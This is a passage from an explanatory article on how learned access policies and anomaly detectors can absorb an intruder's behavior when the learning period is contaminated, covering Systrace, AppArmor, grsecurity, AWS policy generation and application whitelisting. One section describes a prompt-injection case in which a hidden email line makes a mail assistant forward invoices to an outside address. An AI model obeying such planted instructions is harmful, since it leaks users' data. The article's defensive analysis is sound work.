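# When the learning period is compromised: how access policies and anomaly detectors learn an attacker's behavior

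## Learned policies and the assumption of a clean learning period

An access policy specifies which files, network addresses, system functions or tools a program, user or AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as file readers or mail) may use. The operating system, or another layer that the program cannot bypass, checks each request and refuses any that the policy does not permit. Such policies exist because ordinary permissions are broad. On a traditional Unix machine, a program has the rights of the user who started it, so an attacker who takes over a web server running as administrator can do almost anything on that machine. An access policy limits the attacker to what the web server is allowed to do.

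*Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) describes Systrace, a system Provos built to apply rules to system calls, the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. He chose system calls because a program can make lasting changes to a machine only through them. He defines a good policy as one that permits the actions a program needs for its intended function and denies everything else. The paper includes part of a policy for a name server, the program that translates internet names into numeric addresses. The rules let the server listen for queries on port 53, move into two particular folders, lock itself into a third and connect to the system log.

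Writing a policy by hand is slow because the list of what a program needs is long and obscure. The sample policy for the Apache web server in *Grsecurity ACL Documentation V1.5* (Spengler, 2003) has separate entries for the shared libraries, the temporary folder, the web pages and a log folder that the server may add to but not otherwise change. It also lists the five administrator privileges the server keeps, the port on which it accepts visitors and the port it uses to look up names. If the author leaves out a line, some part of the server stops working, perhaps weeks later, while an unnecessary line gives an attacker something to use. An outsider can hardly know the right list in advance. Provos thought it impossible to define a correct policy without knowing every path through the code that an uncompromised program may take. The Unix host monkey.org, which used Systrace to confine more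 than two hundred users, needed separate policies for about 250 applications.

### Record, generate, enforce

Learning mode replaces most of this writing. The administrator first turns on learning mode for a program and uses the program as people normally would. During this learning window, the system logs what the program does and blocks none of it. A tool then turns the log entries into allow rules. In the last stage, enforcement, the administrator switches the rules on, and the system blocks or reports whatever they do not cover.

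AppArmor, a Linux security system that keeps a profile of rules for each confined program, also calls its recording stage "complain mode". The manual, from the software company Novell, describes the effort of writing profiles without the tools as "substantial". One tool switches the program to complain mode, marks a place in the system log and prompts the administrator to try as many of the program's functions as possible. A second tool goes through the log and prompts the administrator about each request that the profile does not yet cover. If a network service has read a configuration file, for instance, the administrator can allow the access, deny it, write a different rule or accept a pattern that also covers similar files. A mail client may need only a short session, but Novell expected recording for servers to run for days or weeks, across machine restarts.

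Grsecurity, a set of security additions to the Linux kernel, needs less input from the administrator. In learning mode, it allows accesses that the current policy would refuse and logs them. If the initial policy permits nothing, the log therefore records every access a program makes. Grsecurity then shortens this record through generalization, which replaces recorded actions with a broader pattern. In the 2003 version, four or more similar accesses within one folder produced a rule for the whole folder. Generalization is useful because a program that writes temporary files, for example, will later create files whose names are not in the log.

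During a training run, Systrace compares each system call, including details such as the file name, with the policy so far. If no rule fits, it appends one that permits the call. Rules that contain random file names need some editing afterwards. In Provos's example, a program created a temporary file called confJ31A69, and the edited rule permits any file in that folder whose name begins with "conf".

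The case for learning rests on more than convenience. In 2003, Spengler advised administrators to use the learning mode because "It can create ACLs better than you can" (an ACL, or access control list, is his term for a policy). He gives the reason in his slides *RBAC Tutorial* (Spengler, 2012). A policy that a software distributor ships has to work in every configuration that customers might choose, so it grants more than any single customer needs, whereas a learned policy follows how people use the software on one particular system. However, a learned policy can also permit an intruder's actions, because the log records everyone's use of the software, including the intruder's.

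### Detectors that learn what is normal

Anomaly detectors, like learned policies, depend on a learning period. A detector builds its first profile of normal behavior during a training period of days, sometimes weeks, and raises an alarm when activity departs from that profile. The 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a network profile in which web traffic averages 13% of bandwidth during working hours; a day with far more would trigger an alert. Because the detector compares activity with normal behavior rather than a catalog of known attacks, it can detect an attack nobody has seen before.

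Access policies and anomaly detectors differ mostly in how they respond to a mismatch. A policy blocks the action, while a detector reports it to a person who decides what to do. This distinction isn't strict. An AppArmor profile that an administrator leaves in complain mode only logs violations, and Systrace logs the calls it denies, which Provos searched for users with unusual behavior. He also noticed that automatic policy generation has the same problems as the profiling of normal system calls in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998). Both require someone to exercise the program thoroughly enough to cover its normal behavior, without anything abnormal happening in the meantime.

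Failing each of these requirements causes a different kind of error. If the learning window misses legitimate behavior, the system may later block that behavior or report it as an attack, which is a false positive. NIST gives the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run during training, it will probably set off an alarm when it does run. If the window contains an attack, the system counts the attack's behavior as normal and later allows it or fails to report it, which is a false negative. False positives are easier to find because they break programs or raise unnecessary alerts, and people complain. A false negative gives no such sign, and in a sense the system is working correctly, since the attacker's action matches a rule or profile that the system learned.

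Contamination is the presence of attack behavior in training data that people assume to be clean, whether or not anyone intended it to be there. A worm that was already spreading through an office when the administrator switched on learning mode contaminates the log, even though its maker never thought about learning systems. In poisoning, someone deliberately places data in the training set to change what the system learns. NIST's glossary entry for *data poisoning* describes an adversary who controls part of the training data. All poisoning that enters supposedly clean data is contamination, but most of the contamination that an ordinary administrator should expect may well be accidental. NIST calls the inadvertent inclusion of malicious activity in a profile "a common problem" with anomaly-based products.

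### Two conditions, and how each fails

All these systems rely on the assumption that the behavior they record is legitimate. Provos wrote that when Systrace generates a policy automatically, he assumes that the application contains no malicious code and that it "operates only with benign data". If either condition is false, the resulting policy might permit undesirable actions.

A trojanized program, one with a hidden malicious function built in, breaks the first condition. Suppose a mail program from a tampered download sends the user's address book to a stranger's server whenever it starts. An administrator installs it on a brand-new machine, switches on learning mode and gives it only harmless test messages. The connection to the stranger's server still appears in the log, next to the connection to the mail server, and a tool that turns log entries into rules has no basis for treating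 them differently. Neither a clean machine nor clean input helps here, because the malicious behavior comes from the program's own code. Checking where the program came from would help, as would having someone read the server addresses in the log. A trojan that stays dormant until the learning window closes is less likely to succeed, because its connection never enters the log and enforcement will block it later unless a generalized rule happens to cover it.

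A program with no malicious code can still break the second condition, because most large programs contain bugs, and some bugs let an attacker take control by sending carefully crafted input. For example, an attacker might send such input to the name server during its learning window and make it start a command shell. The program on the disk is still exactly the one its makers released, so a check of its origin finds nothing, but the log now contains a name server that starts a shell. Whether this happens depends on who sends what, and when. A test machine that receives only the administrator's queries will probably never show this behavior, while a public server might show it within an hour or not for years.

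The second condition is in tension with the reason for having a policy. In Provos's threat model, a program needs a policy because it has errors that an adversary knows about and the defender does not. Automatic generation requires that nobody exploit any of those errors while the system is learning. Both can hold, since an hour of learning gives an attacker much less opportunity than years of operation. But the second condition depends on luck or isolation, and a longer learning period gives attackers more time to exploit an error.

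Starting on a clean machine helps, but it does not ensure a clean learning period. Provos assumes separately that the file system is secure, because an adversary who controls it could rewrite the policies or replace trusted programs with malicious ones, without needing to influence the learning. A fresh installation from verified sources goes a long way toward meeting that assumption and the first condition. It does little for the second, because inspecting the machine at the start cannot establish what strangers will send it later. In *Security Anti-Pattern* (2006), Brindle similarly complained that learning on a connected production machine means writing policy for a system nobody knows to be in a good state. Hofmeyr and his colleagues recorded normal behavior from live use as well as from deliberate exercises, and the live recordings raised the question of how to know that nobody was exploiting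 the system at the time.

"Data" also includes the commands that someone types into a shell, so for a shell the second condition applies to the person at the keyboard. Someone who logs in with a stolen password runs an untampered shell on an uncompromised machine, and everything they do is recorded under the account holder's name. For a detector that watches a whole network, both conditions must hold for every program on every machine whose traffic it sees. When administrators profile many programs at once over several weeks, as Novell's manual recommends for servers, both conditions must hold for every program they profile.

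Provos provided for cases in which his assumptions fail. Systrace can show the user the details of each call that the policy does not cover, and the user then permits the call, denies it or stops the program. AppArmor's questions about the log serve a similar purpose after the fact. Both have a person review recorded behavior before it becomes a rule, and depend on that person telling an unfamiliar but legitimate action from a hostile one. Provos conceded that a notification from Systrace might mean either that the program has reached a new part of its code or that a security compromise is happening.

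The second condition is harder to meet with AI agents. A conventional program mishandles hostile input only if it has a suitable bug and the sender knows how to reach it, so many learning windows will pass without incident. An agent can mishandle such input without a bug, because its job is to read text and act on it, and its language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page or message as text. Instructions hidden in the page or message can therefore steer the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's mail, and one message contains a line, invisible on the screen, telling the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, its trace (the recorded sequence of its tool calls) shows that it read mail, opened a few files and sent a message, all of which are normal for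 a mail assistant. If the run falls within the learning window, the policy can end up including the outside address as a permitted recipient.

Nobody tampered with the agent in this example, and the machine was clean throughout. The second condition failed because an inbox ordinarily accepts mail from strangers. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026), which learns policies from agent runs, still makes the older assumption that users supply valid inputs and that no misleading activity occurs during the learning period. How well this assumption holds depends on the agent. An agent that handles only documents written by its own user comes fairly close to meeting it, although those documents may contain passages the user pasted from somewhere else.

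## How an intrusion during learning becomes a permission

Systrace builds its policy one system call at a time. When a program in its training run asks to open a file, Systrace translates the request into readable text, resolving the file's full path and any symbolic links (files that point to other files). It then goes through the policy's existing statements for that kind of call until one matches. If none does, it appends a statement that permits exactly this call, for example `fswrite: filename eq "/tmp/confJ31A69" then permit`. The program continues to its next call.

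Let P be the set of permit statements and c the program's next call. If a statement in P matches c, P stays the same; otherwise P becomes P ∪ {permit c}. The training run never removes a statement, so at the end P covers every call the program made.

One observation of a call is therefore enough to add it to the policy. Later occurrences match the statement created by the first, so a call made once and a call made a million times each produce a single line. The statement in Provos's example doesn't record the date, the number of calls, the visitor whose request led to the call, or the call's purpose. If an intruder was active during training, the finished policy permits both what the program would have done anyway and what the intruder made it do, and nothing in the file distinguishes the two.

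### A constructed example: fourteen days on a web server

In this invented case, a shop runs a web server and lets customers attach photos to their reviews. The administrator records the server's behavior for 14 days and then switches to enforcement. On day 5, during a ten-minute visit, an intruder notices that the upload form accepts any file, uploads a small script called help.php, and opens it in a browser so that the server runs it. The intruder uses the script to start a shell, read a file containing the passwords for the backup system, and connect to an outside address.

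The table lists the rules that result if the shell runs under the web server's policy. It leaves out shared libraries and other small accesses. In Systrace, a child process inherits its parent's policy unless an administrator arranges for the new program to switch to its own.

| Kind of action | Rules from the shop's normal business | Rules from the intruder on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept connections | Port 443 | None needed |
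| Read files | The shop's pages; /etc/web/site.conf; each customer photo | /srv/www/uploads/help.php; /etc/backup/passwords.conf |
| Write files | /var/log/web/access.log; /srv/www/uploads/ plus the name of each photo | /srv/www/uploads/help.php |
| Start programs | /usr/bin/resize, which shrinks photos | /bin/sh |
| Connect outward | 198.51.100.20, port 443 (the payment service) | 203.0.113.7, port 443 |

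The rules learned from the intruder look ordinary. In the policies that Provos analyzed, 24% of the statements permitted reading files, 6% writing them and 5% starting other programs, so a rule that lets a server start a program is not unusual. Each file also gets one line however often it was read, even if the shop's home page was read 300,000 times during the learning period and the password file once.

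The intruder comes back on day 20, several days after enforcement began. The script can still start the shell, read the password file and connect to the same outside machine without causing a violation. If the shop has changed its backup passwords in the meantime, the intruder gets the new ones, because the rule allows reading the file regardless of its contents.

However, the policy also applies to every call the shell makes, so starting a shell does not give the intruder access to the rest of the machine. The system refuses if the intruder tries to read another user's files, run a network scanner or connect to a second outside machine. It would also refuse to save a second script under a new name, at least while the rules name exact files.

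Some of these refusals matter less than they seem to. The server has to answer visitors on port 443, so the script can print the password file as a web page, and the intruder can read it in a browser without the server opening an outgoing connection. Provos acknowledged that even under a clean policy, an adversary can still abuse what a program legitimately does. The rules also apply to later intruders, so someone else who takes over the server a year later through a different bug can start the shell and read the passwords too.

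An intrusion can also keep a prohibition out of a policy. *Lic-Sec* (2020) generates AppArmor profiles for containers, which run programs with their own files, apart from the rest of the machine. It can write rules that forbid a container from reading, changing or running the common shells, but it omits them if any shell, even one started by an intruder, appeared during the tracing period.

### What generalization adds

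Exact rules would soon fail in this shop, because the first customer to upload a photo on day 15 would get an error. The administrator needs broader rules, but these also extend the permissions learned from the intruder's activity. The next table shows what the intruder could do on day 20 under three versions of the policy. In the second version, every file rule covers the whole folder. The third also replaces each outside address with any address on the same port.

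| Intruder's action on day 20 | Exact file and address | Whole folder | Whole folder, any address on that port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run help.php, start /bin/sh, reread the password file | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Connect to 203.0.113.7 on port 443 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Upload and run a second script | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| Start another program in /bin | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
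| Read other files in /etc/backup | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| Connect to a new address on port 443 | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
| Read files in a user's home folder | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Connect outward on port 22 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Some of these permissions would exist without the intrusion. The customers' photos alone would open the uploads folder, so a second script would be allowed even after a clean learning period. The payment service alone would open port 443 to every address. The intrusion adds access to /bin and /etc/backup, folders the web server had no reason to use. Because the rules cover whole folders, reading one file in a folder during the learning period creates permission to read every file in it.

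Grsecurity is more careful than the table suggests, because it widens a rule to cover a folder only after four similar accesses. An intruder who read a single backup file would have left a rule for that file alone. But grsecurity uses the count only to widen rules, not to decide whether an action should get a rule, so an intruder who read four backup files would have gained access to the whole folder.

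Spengler's sample policy for the Apache web server is permissive even though no intruder was involved. It lets Apache run the shell bash and read nearly everything under /etc that ordinary file permissions allow. It limits outgoing connections to the port for looking up names but allows them to any address, so an attacker could still send data out to their own server listening on that port. Under a policy like this, the intruder from day 5 would have gained little from being recorded during the learning period.

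The coarsest policies list only which system calls a program may use, with no file names or addresses. *Timeloops* (2022) is about learning such policies for small networked services. If the intruder started a shell during learning, a policy like this would let the server start any program. The shop's server would have that permission anyway, because it starts a photo resizer. Almost any web server also reads files and opens connections, and Provos found that the programs at monkey.org needed 71 different system calls on average.

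### Malicious programs, stolen accounts and administrators

Malicious code that is in a program from the start, as in the tampered mail program, enters the record without any intruder.

Jamrozik (2018) developed sandbox mining, in which an automatic test generator explores an app and the app may afterwards do only what it did under test. He argued that this makes a backdoor or delayed attack very hard to carry out covertly, because either it runs during the tests, where it can do no damage, or the sandbox blocks it later as a change in behavior. The argument works well against code that stays dormant during testing. If the code acts during testing, the protection depends on someone reading the results and recognizing the strange address the app contacted. If nobody does, the app keeps contacting that address after the tests, now with real data and with permission.

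A stolen account can have the same effect in the cloud. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, records what each account does in a log called CloudTrail. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that reads up to 90 days of this log for one user or role (a set of permissions that several people or programs can take on) and produces a policy template from the permissions used. Suppose a thief obtains a reporting job's access key during those 90 days and uses it to start virtual machines for mining cryptocurrency. The log records this as the job's activity, so the template includes starting virtual machines along with the actions that are part of its real work.

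No one has to switch on a learning mode for this, because the log already exists. The learning window is a past period when nobody had a particular reason to guard the account.

AWS's tool leaves more to the administrator than Systrace does. Where a permission can be limited to particular resources, the template has a placeholder for the administrator to fill in. For some services the tool reports only that the account used the service, and the administrator picks the actions from a menu. The tool does not list actions on stored data, such as reading files in Amazon's S3 storage. A thief who only copied files would therefore add no file-reading action to the template, but the template would also give a reviewer little sign of the theft.

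AWS notes that the tool reviews denied actions as well as successful ones, but doesn't explain whether a denied action can end up in the template. If it can, the new policy might permit something that the thief tried and the old policy blocked. If it can't, the generated policy can only preserve what the stolen account could already do, and it usually replaces a broader policy.

A policy learned from an intruder's activity may also pass the intruder's permissions to other people. AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity*, a walkthrough for administrators, suggests picking a user whose usage "exemplifies the role", generating a policy from that user's activity and attaching it to the role. If an intruder was using that user's password, everyone who takes on the role receives the permissions the intruder used. The walkthrough also mentions a practice that mostly avoids this, in which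 test accounts carry out a fixed set of tasks for a short time.

Administrators can widen a policy with no attacker present. In *Newbie question*, a thread on the grsecurity forum, DirtyHarry (2007) wrote that the quickstart guide forbids running any command as root, the Unix administrator account, during learning, and wondered how anyone could run the machine afterwards. Grsecurity confines root too, and administrators do their work under a separate admin role with its own password.

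Five years later, in *RBAC learning mode question*, mrspaghetti (2012) asked on the same forum which tasks count as administrative. Spengler replied that nearly all work one would do as root belongs under the admin role, because otherwise the learned policy would permit the same actions to an attacker with root's rights. Suppose an administrator installs software and edits the list of user accounts as root during the learning window. These actions are legitimate, so they don't count as contamination, but the learned rules now permit them for root, the account that attackers most want to take over. If the administrator does this work under the admin role instead, an attacker who becomes root still lacks that role's password.

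A later contributor to the thread, peetaur, reported that grsecurity appends to an existing log file when an administrator starts learning again. An administrator who finds an intruder, repairs the machine and repeats the learning into the old file will therefore generate the intruder's rules again.

### "Status quo encapsulation"

In *Security Anti-Pattern*, Brindle called this way of building policies status quo encapsulation, meaning that a security mechanism is wrapped around whatever the system is already doing. He argued that an idle machine cut off from the network will not show the interactions that production use involves, so the administrator has to learn the policy on a machine that is in service. That machine is exposed to untrusted people, and from then on the administrator cannot know whether one of them has already broken in. Brindle recalled colleagues in a college IT job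 who installed Windows on networked workstations and added the service packs and virus scanners afterwards. A worm infected the machines before anyone had started them for the first time.

Unless someone inspects the policy closely, which Brindle thought very difficult on complex systems, it continues to allow the exploit and hides it. If the shop had learned its policy in two clean weeks, the shell on day 20 would cause a violation, and an administrator reading the log might ask why a web server started a shell. Under the contaminated policy, the shell causes no violation. In this one respect the shop may be worse off than with no policy, because the administrator takes an empty violation log as a sign that nothing is wrong.

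Systrace offers a partial remedy, because an administrator can also have it log permitted calls. The configuration at monkey.org logged every denied call and the calls that start programs or open connections. The intruder's shell would appear in such a log even though the policy allows it, but somebody would still have to find it among roughly 350,000 entries from 142 users over two months.

Brindle's follow-up post, *Top-down vs. Bottom-up Policy Development* (2006), adds that the risk recurs when a system's configuration changes. A policy learned from the whole system no longer fits, and the administrator has to profile the system again while it is not in a known good state. Brindle wrote as a supporter of SELinux, a rival Linux access control system, and preferred its approach. SELinux came with policies for 177 applications, written by security professionals who traced unexpected behavior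 to its cause before deciding whether to permit it.

A commenter called nix made the opposing case in LWN's *Comments on "The AppArmor debate begins"* (2006), a discussion on a Linux news site. nix pointed out that people are supposed to run learning mode while nobody is attacking the program, and that the resulting policy allows the program only what it did in that time. Another commenter, Method, linked to Brindle's post and answered that a mail program fetching mail from a server is already out of its known good state. This answer weakens the advice to learn while nobody is attacking, since the administrator cannot tell whether anyone is. But nix's second point still holds, because the policy blocks an intruder from doing anything that did not happen during learning.

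The learned permissions help some intruders more than others. A worm does the same few things every day, so a policy learned around it may permit nearly all it needs, though rules that list exact addresses would stop it from reaching new victims. If a person broke in on day 5 to look around and returns on day 20 with other plans, the policy will block some of what they try. An intruder who knows that learning is in progress can avoid this by doing once each thing they might need later. This takes little effort when a single observation is enough to permit an action, and the main risk is that someone reads the log.

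The same discussion shows how little a reader can tell from a learned rule. A generated profile for the mail program Thunderbird included the privilege of changing user identity, an odd thing for it to need. When asked, Crispin Cowan, the architect of AppArmor, could not explain it. He said that learning mode "just records the actions that the application performs", and that one could try blocking the privilege to find out. Nobody suggested an attack, and there probably was none, but a rule learned from an attack would have looked the same.

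In a later exchange on the site, under nix (2012), in *LSS*, Spengler argued that policies written by experts have faults too. He wrote that SELinux's developers had been letting programs override all file permissions when overriding them for reading would have been enough. He suspected that they had used a tool that turns logged refusals into rules, which is a simple form of learning. This is a fair objection to the claim that careful authors write tight policies. It doesn't answer Brindle's point about intruders, since an expert who grants too much has at least not based the permissions on an intruder's behavior.

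### What anyone has measured

No published experiment seems to have planted an attack during a confinement profile's learning window and then measured what the finished policy let the attacker do, so the shop example is inferred from how the published algorithms work. Researchers tend to exclude attacks before learning begins. According to *Timeloops*, tools that learn by running a program typically use inputs known to be safe, such as the developers' own tests.

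The nearest thing to a measurement comes from *Scaling Up*, in which Handrick, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) tested sandbox mining as a way to detect malware in repackaged Android apps, which are copies that someone has altered and republished. They ran a test generator on each original app and recorded which sensitive functions it called, such as those that read the contact list. They then did the same with the copy and counted it as malware if it called any sensitive function that the original had not. The original serves as the learning window, so the method assumes that it is clean. To check this, the researchers looked up the originals on VirusTotal, a service that combines more than 60 antivirus engines. They discarded 661 pairs in which the original carried a malware label, about one in seven of the pairs that had passed their earlier technical checks.

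The proportion is weak evidence about ordinary software, because collections of repackaged apps are an unusual sample. It still shows that a supposedly clean baseline can fail inspection fairly often. Testing the 661 discarded pairs separately would have come close to a contamination experiment, since it would have shown how often malware in the original keeps malware in the copy from being detected.

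On the remaining 4,076 pairs, the method's F1 score, which falls both when it misses malware and when it raises false alarms, was 0.54, against 0.89 on the 102 pairs used in earlier studies. Much of the loss came from gappusin, a family of adware. The method missed 1,170 of the family's 1,337 samples, although no original in the set was labeled as malware. It misses a copy when the copy calls no sensitive function beyond those the original called. Some of these copies may not have shown their malicious behavior while the test generator ran, in which case enforcement could still catch them later. Others presumably needed only functions that the original also used, and a mined sandbox that records only function names would let them through even after a clean learning period.

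## Choosing where and for how long to learn

In *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, a draft of their 1998 paper, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji asked how to be sure that nobody is exploiting a working system while its normal behavior is being recorded. Their detector stores the short sequences of system calls that a program makes, so any sequence an intruder causes during the recording will look normal later. They suggested either recording in the real environment and watching it very carefully, or recording in an isolated environment where no intrusion can happen.

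Careful watching takes people's time and works only if they would recognize an attack. Learning in isolation is incomplete, because a closed environment cannot reproduce everything that happens in an open one. The problem is worst for programs such as the mail server sendmail, whose purpose is to communicate with the outside world.

Hofmeyr and colleagues relied on careful monitoring for their own live recording. At MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, they traced lpr, the Unix program that sends files to a printer, on 77 hosts for two weeks and collected 2,766 print jobs. The one attack on lpr they knew of needs 1,000 print jobs in close succession, which they would easily have noticed because the laboratory never printed more than 200 jobs in a day. They conceded that this "does not guarantee" a record free of intrusions. It excluded only the attack they later used to test the detector.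 They also noted that the problem is harder when nobody knows beforehand what the intrusion will look like, which is the situation anomaly detectors are for.

### The chance that learning overlaps an intrusion

Suppose that intrusions begin at an average rate of L per host per day and stay undetected for D days on average, and that learning runs for T days on H hosts. An intrusion overlaps the learning window if it begins during the window or up to D days before it, a stretch of T + D days. The expected number of overlapping intrusions is therefore H × L × (T + D). If intrusions begin independently of one another, the chance of at least one is

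1 − exp(−H × L × (T + D)).

With the invented values L = 0.001 (about one intrusion per host every three years) and D = 10, one host has a 2.4% chance of an overlap in 14 days and a 9.5% chance in 90 days. For 77 hosts over 14 days, the scale of the MIT recording, the chance of at least one overlap is 84%.

Ten days is probably too short for D. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, covers investigations from 2025. Intruders in those cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers inside companies.

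The formula uses a mean, however, and a few very long intrusions can pull the mean far above the median. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on network equipment, averaged 393 days. IBM and the Ponemon Institute publish a mean time to identify a breach, which was 183 days across the 602 breached organizations in their latest survey, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

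The table uses the same invented value of L and varies D. The last row assumes that every host is clean when learning begins, so only new intrusions count.

| Days undetected (D) | 1 host, 14 days | 1 host, 90 days | 77 hosts, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (invented) | 2.4% | 9.5% | 84% |
| 14 (Mandiant, median) | 2.8% | 9.9% | 88% |
| 122 (Mandiant, median for espionage) | 13% | 19% | over 99% |
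| 183 (IBM and Ponemon, mean) | 18% | 24% | over 99% |
| 0 (clean start) | 1.4% | 8.6% | 66% |

These percentages are easy to overinterpret. L and D must describe the same kind of intrusion, and the published times come from serious incidents, since common malware that a virus scanner removes within the hour never reaches Mandiant. If serious intrusions occur at a tenth of the invented rate and go undetected for 183 days, the chance of contamination over a two-week window is 2% for one host and 78% for at least one of the 77. Real intrusions also cluster, because a worm that reaches one machine in an office often reaches others there. For the same average rate, clustering makes it more likely that every host is clean throughout the window, but when one is compromised, more of the others tend to be too. The percentages also count intrusions that never touch the profiled program and those discovered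 during the window, after which a careful administrator would discard the record and start again.

The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single number. When intrusions last for months, most of the risk comes from intruders who arrived before learning began, so a shorter window does little to keep them out of the record. With D at 183, cutting the window on one host from 14 days to one lowers the chance only from 18% to 17%, whereas a clean start lowers it to 1.4%. A shorter window does still give an intruder less time to add to the record.

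Learning from old logs is particularly risky. AWS's policy generator reads up to 90 days of account history, and an intrusion as long as the average BRICKSTORM case could span that whole period, leaving no clean activity for comparison. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, notes that organizations that keep logs for only 90 days cannot see how such an intruder got in.

### What a short or artificial recording misses

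A longer learning period captures more normal behavior, so the detector raises fewer false alarms. Hofmeyr and his colleagues built profiles from random samples of the MIT print jobs and counted the false positives on the remaining jobs. With 700 jobs, about three or four days of printing, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day across the laboratory. With 1,400 jobs, about a week of printing, the rate halved. At the invented rates, with D at 10, the extra half week raises the chance of an overlap on 77 hosts from 65% to 73%. Someone who has already accepted a 65% chance may well accept 73% to halve the false alarms.

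The traced false alarms came from odd but legitimate events. In one case, a user tried to print on a machine that lacked the file through which lpr reaches the print service. In another, the job was so large that lpr ran out of disk space for its log. More recording will capture some of these events, but nobody can know which ones are still missing. The study's closest sign that learning is complete is that the number of new sequences leveled off, with little growth after 1,000 jobs for the shorter sequence lengths.

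Long recordings may have another drawback even when they are clean. They can add rare behavior to the profile, some of which may resemble an attack, so a growing profile could hide intrusions. This did not happen in the print data. A profile built from the full two weeks detected the known attack as strongly as before, but that was the only attack available for testing.

The risk of overlap grows with the number of hosts as well as the number of days, while coverage depends on how much those hosts are used. At the University of New Mexico, the same researchers traced lpr on a single host for three months and collected 1,234 jobs. At the invented rates, with D at 10, that host had about a 10% chance of an overlap, against 84% at MIT, and yielded nearly half as many jobs. It also produced fewer distinct sequences, 569 against 876. Learning on one busy machine is therefore safer than learning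 on dozens of idle ones, but the system learns less about how other people work.

Isolated recording replaces users with a test suite. For sendmail, Hofmeyr and colleagues wrote 112 messages that varied in length, content, sender and route, including forwarded and bounced mail. They recorded more than 1.5 million system calls while nobody outside could send the program anything. They could also rerun the same messages on each operating system and configuration, which partly answers Brindle's complaint that every configuration change means learning again on an exposed machine.

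A test suite covers only what its author thought of. Because the 112 messages defined normal behavior, the researchers did not know how many false alarms real mail would cause. But a suite can deliberately exercise a legitimate feature that real users touch once a year. The researchers suggested combining synthetic and live recording but did not say in what proportion.

### Clean reference machines

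Application control systems, which permit only listed programs to run, can build their list by scanning the files on a machine instead of watching its behavior. This shrinks the learning window to almost nothing, so the machine only needs to be clean at the moment of the scan.

In *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) recommend building the list of permitted software by scanning a "clean host". This is a host whose operating system no end user has ever accessed, such as a machine freshly built from a fully patched image. They warn that scanning any other host risks adding malware to the list.

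For machines already in service, the guide recommends scanning for malware before installing the control software, then either removing what the scan finds or rebuilding the machine. The scan can't guarantee a clean whitelist, although the guide says it "will ensure" that no malware enters. Elsewhere, the guide calls traditional detection largely ineffective against customized malware and presents whitelisting as the better defense. If the scanner misses a customized program, the whitelist will permit it. Rebuilding the machine avoids this problem but takes more work.

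Microsoft's *Create a WDAC policy using a reference computer* follows the same approach for Windows application control, now called App Control for Business. An administrator builds one "golden" machine for each type of server, checks that it is free of malware and that each application on it is trustworthy, then scans it to create a policy that all servers of that type will share. The instructions also suggest removing tools that can run arbitrary code, such as the build program msbuild.exe, because malware could use them if the policy permitted them.

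Golden machines suit servers and cash registers, which do the same job everywhere. Employees' laptops differ from each other, and Microsoft describes another procedure for those already in use. A script scans each laptop and permits all the software it finds, so each one serves as its own golden machine and people can keep working. The result is what Brindle calls status quo encapsulation. The sample scan skips the Windows folder and users' personal folders, so it creates no rule for malware there, but it would permit a malicious program installed among the ordinary applications. In the formula, T is near zero and D is back at its full value. If intruders go undetected for 183 days and L has its invented value, each laptop has about a 17% chance of carrying an intruder on the day of the scan.

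### Deciding when learning may end

Even when learning starts on a clean system, administrators must decide when to end it. Microsoft advises them to deploy every App Control policy change in audit mode first, which logs whatever the policy would have blocked but lets it run. Administrators divide their devices into groups, or "rings", and set the conditions for moving the policy from one ring to the next in advance. They then check that the logged events match what they expected.

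Audit mode is also a learning mode. Microsoft's *Use audit events to create App Control policy rules* explains how to turn the log into allow rules and tells administrators to check that the new rules cover only software they want. The tool writes rules only for files that are still on the disk, so malware that ran and then deleted itself gets no rule unless an administrator adds one by hand. Sedgewick and colleagues note that audit mode can log malware but cannot stop it.

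A quiet log is a natural signal to stop learning because it means the policy covers current activity. That activity may include an intruder's program, which causes no events if the policy already permits it. Malware that does the same things every day even helps the record stabilize.

Two inventors at the software company VMware added a check for suspicious behavior. Vijayvargiya and Hasbe (2022), in *System and Method for Automatically Adjusting the Learning Mode Duration*, patented a scheme for virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. Their complaint about fixed learning periods was that a database server repeats a few actions while other machines run many programs with many connections. The patent gives these example settings:

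1. The system learns for at least one week.
2. It then watches the machine for several hours and compares its behavior with the learned list. It also looks for suspicious activity, such as someone gaining shell access, disabling the virus scanner or making an illegitimate network connection.
3. If the behavior is close enough to the list and nothing suspicious happened, enforcement begins.
4. Otherwise, learning continues for three more days and the system checks again.
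5. After three weeks without a pass, learning stops extending and the administrator receives a notice that the machine cannot switch to enforcement.

The suspicion check improves on waiting for a quiet log because it can delay enforcement on a machine whose behavior has stopped changing. But it covers only the hours after each learning period, so a shell that an intruder opened on day 3 and never used again would not delay enforcement. Vijayvargiya and Hasbe also describe no step that deletes suspicious behavior from the list or restarts the learning. If the check catches an intruder, the machine spends three more days in learning mode with the intruder still on it, and what the intruder does in those days may be added to the list. For a machine under attack, the most useful part of the scheme is probably the notice sent to a person after three weeks. Sending it at the first suspicious event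 and discarding the record would be better for dealing with contamination, but would cause more interruptions, since administrators open shells too.

Learning can also continue after enforcement begins. Many application control products let an administrator name trusted updaters, such as the software that installs patches, and then add whatever those updaters install or change to the list of allowed programs. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that compromising one trusted entity could compromise the whole list. The alternative is to approve every update by hand, but patched programs may not run until someone does.

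### When the program itself is malicious

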